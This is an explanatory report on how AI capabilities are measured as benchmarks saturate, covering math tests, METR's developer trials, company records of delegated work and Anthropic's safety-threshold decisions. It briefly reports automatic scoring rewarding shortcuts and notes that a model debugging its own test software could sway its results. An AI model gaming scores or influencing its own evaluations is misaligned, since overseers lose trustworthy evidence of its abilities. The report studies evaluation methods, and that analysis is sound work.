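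Contamination is a possible weakness, because the original programs are open-source and models have probably seen their code. Agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some they apparently had memorised. This suggests memorisation wasn't decisive, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

### Problems that nobody has solved

FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to answer, so it doesn't rely on humans outperforming AI. Because there is no answer key, Epoch AI chooses problems for which a program can check a proposed solution.

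One example is the Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. There are too many possible grids to try them all, but a program can quickly check a proposed one by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026 a team of three people and Claude reported a solution, and Epoch AI provisionally counted the problem as solved by AI.

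Once someone has published a solution to a problem, a later model may simply repeat it, so Epoch AI retires the problem and doesn't give models a percentage score. It runs new models on every open problem four times, with a budget of a million output tokens per attempt. Companies' announcements show that AI can solve some important problems, but not how many it tried. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says the fixed list of problems supplies this "denominator".

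The number of solvable problems is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that its programs could accept, for example because the object doesn't exist. The checking programs can also be faulty, and Epoch AI removed two problems in July for that reason. A problem's importance is also hard to judge in advance. In March, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that AI had solved a conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson, and Brian considered the solution publishable in a specialist journal. Four months later, Epoch AI removed the problem because it considered it not notable enough.

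Credit is hard to assign too. When people and AI together solved a problem about a symmetry structure called the Mathieu group M23, Epoch AI first credited the people, because one of them said the human and AI contributions would be practically impossible to separate. In September, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* avoids several of these difficulties by asking for proofs. It has 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Because a disproof counts, a false conjecture is still a fair task, and the test can include general statements as well as objects to construct. People only have to check that each Lean statement means the same as the original conjecture.

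With one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. Claude Fable 5.1 and three other models resolved none. A difference of two successes would normally be well within chance, but GPT-6 Astra resolved the same two conjectures every time in further attempts. Those attempts had varying budgets and set-ups, and they added three more solutions:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
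|---|---|---|---|
| 74, on colouring graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 |
| 1, on sets whose subsets have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, on trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on the number of edges in graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Conjecture 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The test's main weakness is the opposite of saturation, since four of the five models scored zero and it can't rank those four. It may also underrate models, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

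### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a mass release of results from an unreleased model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 open problems, 42% of them with complete Lean proofs. One of the proofs shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros in only a thin, narrowing sliver of that region. By early December, Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which puts all the nontrivial zeros on a single line. Checking their Lean proof took under 48 hours, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

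These proofs are better evidence than any benchmark score that AI can solve important open problems, but they are less informative about how often it can. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and obtained results on about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the results are full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. However, OpenAI chose the problems, and no other model has been tested on the same set. The average result took computing equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but if each failure used as much as each success, the total computing per result was about 11 times as much.

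The releases also make it harder to maintain a test built on unsolved problems. Companies can now try thousands of such problems with internal models, so a problem may be solved and removed from a benchmark before any public model has attempted it. The problems that remain are harder on average, and a growing share may be impossible. If ten of 50 problems have no solution and AI solves 30 of the others, half of the remaining 20 are impossible. A slowdown in new solutions would then be weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

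### Scores with no natural maximum

Optimisation tests can also measure performance beyond human ability, but their problems remain usable after a model solves them. AlgoTune measures how much agents can speed up general-purpose numerical programs. PostTrainBench measures how well they can post-train a language model, which means training an existing model further to make it more useful. Such tests use human work as a reference, but scores can keep rising after a model matches it. Burnham says there is no reason to stop at 51.1%, the human reference score on PostTrainBench.

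Any new model can take these tests, and a program scores the result. PostTrainBench probably costs more to run, because every attempt includes training a model. Comparisons are fair only if agents have the same hardware and time limit, since both affect how much an agent can improve a program or a model.

When scores plateau on a test with no known maximum, nobody can tell whether the agents have stopped improving or the program is already nearly as fast as it can be. Automatic scoring can also reward shortcuts, as it did on METR's RE-Bench, which has similar tasks. Someone has already chosen the number to improve, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would know what was worth optimising.

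### Mathematics with referees

First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, uses problems whose answers are not easy to grade. The problems come from mathematicians' current research, and the contributors have proved them but not yet published the proofs.

The first batch of problems in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) was an informal trial. The organisers posted ten problems in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could try the problems, and the organisers neither supervised nor graded the attempts. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the company's model had solved at least five, but staff had sometimes suggested strategies to it.

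For the second batch, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) ran four AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty experts then reviewed the 39 solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had produced them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without a second review. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution.

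Referees noticed problems and strengths that an automatic check would miss. The solutions often explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting the contributor's own published proof of a similar theorem, and several solutions borrowed its wording without citing it. But one system impressed the referees with a new approach to a problem about random processes, which it solved and which had taken its contributors four to five weeks. No system made substantial progress on another geometry problem, which had taken Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time, so human time was a poor guide to difficulty for the systems here.

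In October, First Proof (2026) reported nine correct answers out of ten for ProofCouncil, an academic scaffold that combines models from several companies, and seven for GPT-6 Astra on its own. The whole batch cost $1,888 with ProofCouncil and $36 with GPT-6 Astra. A system built on the open model Kimi K3 cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every solution. The test now deducted points for wrong answers so that systems would not waste referees' time. Citation remained a weakness, as only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate references.

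ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each answered two more problems correctly than in June, but this is weak evidence of progress. On ten problems, a rise from seven to nine is little more than one standard error. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring rules changed. Before the June test, the organisers also tried the candidate problems on several models and dropped one that reduced immediately to a known result. The scores therefore don't estimate how often AI can prove a typical research result.

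First Proof is hard to repeat for a different reason than MirrorCode. Running GPT-6 Astra on it cost less than a restaurant meal for two, but every new batch needs ten unpublished results and about thirty experts. The organisers plan the next batch for January 2027. Evaluators can't simply reuse the old one for models released before then, because its problems and solutions are public.

### Borrowing existing judges

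Burnham suggests using institutions that already judge people's work, such as journals, best-paper awards and short-story contests. His model is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Google submitted its AI's proofs anonymously, and the official judges graded them by the same process as the students' proofs and awarded a gold-medal score. Two judges mark each solution against detailed criteria, which they refine as unexpected arguments come in, and then defend their marks in discussion. The Olympiad already had judges and decades of practice, whereas OpenAI had to recruit and organise its own graders for GDPval.

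Tests graded by people can still have a ceiling, and the Olympiad's is 42 points. The openly documented system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes an unofficial test in which Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems. Other AI models checked the proofs, and three former medallists reviewed those checks.

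The official marks also show why AI judges are a risky substitute. On two of the six problems, the AI judges in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* gave credit to proofs that the official graders gave only one point out of seven. Burnham is also doubtful about relying on AI for judgements without precise criteria.

Most kinds of work have no existing contest, like the Olympiad, that evaluators can use as a test. CRUX, a collaboration of researchers, tests agents in real settings where nobody can specify success precisely or grade it automatically, and also collects earlier one-off experiments. In one of those earlier experiments, an Epoch AI researcher asked models to do parts of his own job, including analysing a dataset and writing an article good enough to publish. Such case studies can show in detail where an agent fails, but the task, setting and judges differ each time, so comparing two results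 seldom reveals a trend. Burnham proposes repeating a study every few months, starting while AI still clearly fails, so that evaluators have a settled method when abilities next jump.

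## 2025 and 2026: test results compared with real work

An agent can do well on a test and still be little help to people at work. In early 2025 METR ran an uplift study, which compares people's work with and without AI, and found that experienced programmers were slower when allowed to use AI. When METR repeated the study with newer tools, the results were unreliable because many programmers didn't want to do half their work without AI. AI companies have since begun to publish records of the tasks their staff give to agents. Agents do far worse in those records than METR's time horizons suggest, and people disagree about how much of the gap is real.

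### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They listed 246 real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The jobs took two hours on average.

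Because the programmers defined each job before the coin flip, AI couldn't change what counted as a job. Earlier field studies had found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, but they counted things like lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise those counts without getting more done, by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. METR measured time instead:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

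Jobs took 19% longer with AI than without it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

Almost everyone had expected the opposite. The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. After the study, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Their mistaken belief is probably the trial's most durable finding, because it applies to any later study that relies on asking people how much AI helps them.

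Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, mixed or no evidence for ten, and evidence against six. Many of the factors that seemed to matter were specific to this setting, where the programmers knew the code very well and the projects had strict standards. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, though METR trained them in it. The researchers warn against concluding that the tools were useless elsewhere.

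The slowdown also conflicts less with METR's time horizons than it seems to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, measured by how long the work takes someone new to the code, who may need many times as long as a regular contributor. If a newcomer would need ten hours for one of the trial's two-hour jobs, the model would succeed alone about 9% of the time, according to its fitted curve. A programmer who delegates such a job will usually have to read a failed attempt and repair it or start again.

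### Why the second trial gave no clear answer

METR started a new trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 jobs. METR published the results in February 2026:

| Group | Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

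Both later confidence intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably sped these programmers up, and by more than the estimates suggest, because the trial increasingly left out the programmers and tasks that would have shown the largest gains.

A growing share of programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some jobs for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Some were also less likely to finish jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

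A trial can underestimate the time AI saves if programmers leave out the jobs where it helps most. For example, suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take two hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and half the time on the other four. The true saving across all ten is 23%, but if the programmer submits only the first six, the trial will measure 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so people gave up less money by refusing. The other main problem, which higher pay would not fix, is that people now work on something else while an agent runs. If an agent takes an hour and the programmer spends 50 minutes of it on another job, it isn't clear whether the first job took an hour or ten minutes.

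METR's February progress report says the new data suggest "material acceleration", but in the full update METR calls the data very weak evidence for the size of any increase. The more cautious wording is the better summary. The change from +19% to −18% among returning programmers points towards faster work, but only ten returned, and METR bases its view partly on conversations with participants.

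Every alternative design has a drawback. Giving everyone the same jobs would stop people from holding jobs back, but the jobs would no longer be their own work. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would also stop people from holding jobs back, but even more people would refuse to join. Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, asking how much more *value* they produced with AI rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ. For example, using AI to build a data dashboard that would never have been worth making by hand saves a lot of time but adds little value. The distinction is sensible, but the 2025 trial gives good reason to distrust people's own estimates of either speed or value.

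### Patches that pass the tests

Programmers can also lose time on work that would pass an automatic test. In March 2026 METR reported on a study in which maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, reviewed patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch, and asked them to decide as they would in their normal work. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

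Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Scores based on their decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests. METR's error bars understate the uncertainty in this gap because METR calculated them as if the 68% were exact. That figure is based on 47 patches and has a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%, so an adjusted score of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The maintainers could also have recognised some of the human patches. But the gap was 35 points before the adjustment, and the adjusted gap appeared in all three projects.

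The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug. Failures became less serious in newer models. Claude Opus 4 passed review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were for code quality alone, whereas the older model had more often failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. A score based only on tests would have shown Opus 4's improvement over 3.7 Sonnet but missed much of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Opus 4.

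METR doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt each, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. METR also found weak signs that the gap was growing, but these largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best when released. The study included no models from 2026, so the current gap could be much smaller.

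### OpenAI's records of delegated work

Company records avoid the main problem with METR's second trial, since nobody has to give up AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company's research staff use coding agents. An AI classifier grouped the jobs that staff gave to agents by how long each would take a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out jobs whose outcome was uncertain. Nobody timed a person doing the same work, so the times are the classifier's estimates.

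Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful jobs in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on 18 November and used a revised method. According to EconoTimes, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour jobs without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour jobs, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

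Results also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of jobs that involved writing code to run finished models for users. The average success rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of jobs. If 10% of jobs were monitoring and the rest were this kind of coding, the average would be 30%. If staff then learned where agents work well and gave them more monitoring jobs, until the two types were equally common, the average would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

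OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected the trend. These changes could also make the improvement look smaller than it is, because people who trust an agent more may give it harder jobs. OpenAI's September report describes a shift towards higher-level and longer jobs. Grouping jobs by length removes only part of this effect. The rise is large enough that better models probably account for some of it, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

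OpenAI also published figures on how much its staff use agents. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't show 3.1 times as much research. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing supply had also grown. By October, average runtime had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Runtime includes time an agent spends stuck in a loop as well as time spent on useful work.

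The records contain less evidence about research judgement, because staff rarely delegate it. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of what agents produced, and researchers interviewed for the November report complained of agents' poor judgement and of "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more direct test, and its title states the conclusion. Its researchers asked the people who wrote two unpublished AI papers for the papers' main questions, then gave agents those questions and thousands of dollars of computing credit. Two papers are a small sample, but the agents had to decide which ideas to pursue, which OpenAI's staff rarely ask them to do.

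### Naam's comparison with METR's scale

Naam's criticism of METR's graph relies mostly on these company records. He compares the job length at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside a company with the 80% horizon that METR's scale would give the same models. For models METR hasn't fully measured, he estimates that horizon by converting their scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's single scale of model capability, into hours. He finds that the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

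Google's figures come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October 2026. Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times his estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. These ratios imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the matched METR-style figures are between six and seven hours.

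Naam's figure of 12 minutes is consistent with agents finishing almost half of two-to-four-hour jobs. If typical jobs in OpenAI's two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve of METR's kind through success rates of 46% and 35% gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, though it is a rough extrapolation from two points.

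The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. So the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam argues that progress inside OpenAI has been much slower than forecasts based on METR's trend. That seems right for work that has to succeed 80% of the time, but the same records show rapid progress at the 50% level.

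### How much of the gap is real?

Naam's essay answers the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some real jobs are impossible.

The last of these has a surprisingly large effect on an 80% horizon. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite when it finds them, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to make a program faster than the hardware allows. If a fraction *u* of jobs is impossible for anyone, the success curve becomes

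$$p = (1-u)\,\mathrm{logistic}\big(b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where *t* is the job's length, *h* is the 50% horizon on possible jobs and *b* is the slope, as before. Take a model with a horizon *h* of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6. If every job is possible, its 80% horizon is 2 hours. If 15% are impossible, the model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, because 0.94 × 0.85 = 0.8. It does that only on jobs of about 24 minutes or less. The 80% horizon has shrunk fivefold, although the model is exactly as capable as before. The 50% horizon falls much less, from 10 hours to 6.6.

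If 19% of jobs are impossible, the 80% horizon drops to about four minutes, which accounts for nearly all of the 33-fold difference. If 20% or more are impossible, no job is short enough for an 80% success rate. The ratio between 80% horizons is therefore a very unstable measure of the gap. Classifier mistakes have a similar effect, since even a perfect agent will score only 90% if the classifier marks one success in ten as a failure.

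But impossible jobs can't explain the low success rate on longer jobs. A model whose 80% horizon is 6.6 hours should succeed on about 89% of 2.8-hour jobs. If 19% of the jobs were impossible, that rate would fall to 72%, still far above the 46% that OpenAI reported. Nearly half the jobs would have to be impossible to bring it down to 46%, which is hard to believe unless "impossible" includes requests that people abandoned or explained badly.

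A difference in what an hour means could explain much more. METR counts the hours a skilled newcomer would need. If OpenAI's classifier instead estimates the hours one of the company's own researchers would need, a newcomer would take longer on the same job, because those researchers already know the code. In METR's own repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, a 2.8-hour job would take a newcomer between 14 and 50 hours. The METR-style curve predicts success rates between 67% and 41% for jobs of that length, and the observed rate of 46% is within that range. The ratio comes from only five issues in one repository, so this isn't proof, but it shows that both sets of figures could be roughly right.

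The objection about the ECI is also somewhat persuasive, particularly against the larger ratios. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally correspond to a 50% horizon of more than 130 hours, but METR's 1.1 suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Moss disputes even METR's direct 80% estimates, which he thinks are about ten times too long. If he is right, much of the gap Naam found comes from error in the test results rather than a difference between tests and real work.

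The objection about Anthropic is weaker. Better models at Anthropic would help to explain why the best METR-style horizon is so much longer than OpenAI's in-house one, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios, which compare the companies' own models on both sides. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has published less, which he criticises. Anthropic's main published figure is the share of its AI research and development work that Claude led, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised. According to The Rundown AI, that share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. It is weighted by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it cannot be converted into a horizon.

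### What company records leave out

Delegated jobs would differ from test tasks even if everyone agreed on the hours. Evaluators give every model the same tasks, but researchers choose which jobs to give an agent. They may do the easiest jobs themselves because explaining them would take longer, and the hardest because they expect the agent to fail. In-house success rates therefore cover only the jobs that people thought worth delegating, and those jobs change as opinions of the agents change.

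Leaving out jobs with uncertain outcomes could also distort the results. Suppose OpenAI's November figures also exclude these jobs, and that they make up a fifth of all two-to-four-hour jobs. A reported success rate of 46% would then mean about 37 known successes in every 100 jobs, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 57%. The missing jobs are probably not a random sample, because it is easier to tell whether a program crashed than whether an analysis is sound. Excluding them may make the figures overrepresent the kind of work that tests already cover.

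Counting interventions is difficult too. A researcher may interrupt an agent to rescue it or, as in ordinary teamwork, to suggest a better idea. Only the first is a failure of the agent, but neither case counts as an unaided success. A failure can also be counted as an unaided success if nobody notices the mistake until weeks later. METR's maintainers found faults in patches that had passed every test, and a classifier that looks for a clear outcome could easily miss similar faults.

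OpenAI also chose the measure, ran the classifier and published the results itself. It benefits from figures that show fast progress, since in September it used its measurements to say that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". But it also published unflattering results, including the 25% success rate and its staff's complaints, and it wants all leading companies to be required to report such figures. That makes deliberate distortion less likely, but outsiders still can't check the classifier. An outside evaluator with access to a company's records could do so. However, when METR assessed Anthropic's progress in the autumn, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

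## How safety decisions changed their evidence

AI companies also use capability tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have adopted policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model has certain dangerous abilities. A company that can show a model lacks those abilities can release it under its existing safeguards. Saturation has made this harder to show with test scores. Anthropic's documents describe the resulting change in evidence in the most detail. In 2026 the company relied first on a survey of its own staff and then on measurements of how fast its models were improving.

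### Tests as upper bounds

Evaluators can't directly test whether a model lacks a dangerous ability, so they choose a task that any model with that ability should be able to do. If the model fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability. ARC Evals reasoned this way in 2023 with its 12 tasks. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model has the ability, because the test is usually easier than the dangerous activity.

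Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass their test 99% of the time, and a harmless one 20% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.1%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 35%. A few years later, harmless models have improved and pass 95% of the time, so the chance after a pass is still about 10%. The test is now saturated, and the company can no longer cite a model's result as evidence that it lacks the ability, even though a pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

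A failure is informative only if the model couldn't have passed with better tools or instructions. Anthropic therefore tests versions from several stages of a model's training, including some without the safety training that makes models refuse harmful requests. It uses the highest score any version achieves.

### How Anthropic ran out of tests

Anthropic publishes a system card describing its tests of each new model. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the most difficult question was whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic was concerned that such a model might speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk could no longer keep up.

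The company's tests had gone through much the same stages as public benchmarks. In biology, it still used multiple-choice questions about viruses, on which experts average 22.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, but it had added tasks for agents, such as planning each step of acquiring a virus. For AI research, it had built a set of programming and training tasks, with thresholds based mostly on expert solutions. It also had a set of scaled-down research projects.

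| Job | Threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times (427 with an experimental scaffold) |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Build a scaffold for a weaker model | Score of 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Forecast a time series (hard version) | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of the complex tests | 65.8% |
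| Do scaled-down research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.61 |

The model still fell short on the forecasting and compiler jobs, but Anthropic decided that the tests as a whole could no longer rule out the ability and said it would probably stop using them. In the first row, a new scaffold more than doubled the best result, so the score with the standard scaffold had never been an upper bound on what the model could do.

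Opus 4.6 failed an older test for a lower level of capability while passing most of the tests for the higher one. Anthropic treats the ability to do software jobs of two to eight hours as an earlier checkpoint, and tests for it with 45 of the longest problems in SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 of them on average, just short of the 22.5 required. Faulty problems may be the reason, since OpenAI's audit that month found serious faults in most of the hard SWE-bench Verified problems it checked. If so, failing a test doesn't always show that a model lacks the ability being tested.

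### The survey of 16 staff

The decision on AI research for Opus 4.6 therefore depended mainly on a survey. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher in their field within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. The card for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic published in November 2025, also lists a staff survey, but alongside tests that were less saturated.

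Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It says they either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The final result in the card is 0 out of 16.

The staff's comments are more useful than the count. They wrote that Opus 4.6 sometimes did a week's entry-level work in under a day with some help, but that it lacked "taste", lost track of large codebases and was slow to revise a plan after learning something new. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Anthropic also found in its usage records many real research tasks that the model had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This applies the earlier upper-bound argument to real work instead of a test, and it is probably the best evidence in the card, though readers can't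 see the tasks.

Anthropic called this its most tenuous case yet for ruling out the ability and expected that models could soon cross the threshold. It therefore also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. In that kind of report, Anthropic can argue that a model is unlikely to have dangerous goals or that safeguards would stop it, so the case for safety no longer depends entirely on what the model cannot do.

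Anthropic also disclosed in the card that its staff had used Opus 4.6, often under time pressure, to debug the software that tested it. The company didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own test results.

### Objections to the survey

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz summed up his reaction to the survey as "Yikes". He agreed with the decision to release the model, but thought that the system for making such decisions had broken down and that every other company's system was worse.

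METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) contains the most detailed criticism. Anthropic shared the survey questions with METR for the review. The lowest probability that staff could choose was "<50%", so sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher would have produced a unanimous "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any number.

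METR also thought the survey's wording might encourage reassuring answers. Its title mentioned the safety level at stake, and the main question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic had followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, and one of them never directly said that the model fell below the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

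METR's 2025 trial gives another reason for doubt, because its programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. A survey with the same bias would overstate a model's abilities, which would make safety decisions more cautious. But the Opus 4.6 survey asked what the model could do with tools that didn't exist yet, and METR doubted that people could judge this, particularly if they had spent little time with the model.

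METR also objected to the threshold itself. An AI that ran every experiment while people chose the research direction could speed up progress enormously without fully replacing a researcher.

Anthropic argues that using surveys to measure AI's effect on real work may be cheaper and more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks. It also included ordinary users, because enthusiasts' work might be unusually easy to automate. These are good reasons to survey staff, but they don't address METR's criticisms of how Anthropic surveyed them.

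METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use comes only after release, so a company can use it to confirm that a release was safe but not to decide whether to release a model.

### From a test to a rate of progress

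Anthropic relied on judgement and comparison in its next system cards. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published on 9 June, it judged that the new generation was well below the level of its human engineers and improving at about the expected rate. Three weeks later, Anthropic (2026) ruled out that the smaller Sonnet 5 had reached the threshold, because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. In July, Anthropic found Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research and "not close to substituting" for its research staff.

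Comparing models is reasonable and takes little effort, but it makes the decisions on the weaker models only as reliable as the judgement about Mythos 5. METR had been unable to find an upper limit for that model with its hardest software tasks.

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 includes a threshold that doesn't depend on any one test. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic will consider it met when two conditions hold:

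1. The company's models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI doing the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

This threshold addresses METR's objection that AI could speed up progress without replacing anyone. It also requires Anthropic to measure a rate of progress, which takes a series of models rather than one. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Opus 5.5, and later about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

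### Chan's argument about benchmarks

Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in 2026 that benchmarks were losing their ability to set upper bounds on AI capabilities, using Opus 4.6 as an example. He thinks evaluators can always write harder tests, but each generation of tests costs more and may saturate before it is finished. He forecast that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models.

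As of December 2026 this looks likely, at least for AI research. METR's task suite had nearly saturated by spring, and the title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Some tests from 2026, such as FrontierMath Erdős, still have plenty of headroom. But a model could speed up AI research or help someone build a weapon without being able to settle Erdős's conjectures, so a low score doesn't rule out either ability. To set a useful upper bound, a test must be hard for current models and must also measure an ability that a dangerous model would need. Few unsaturated tests meet the second condition.

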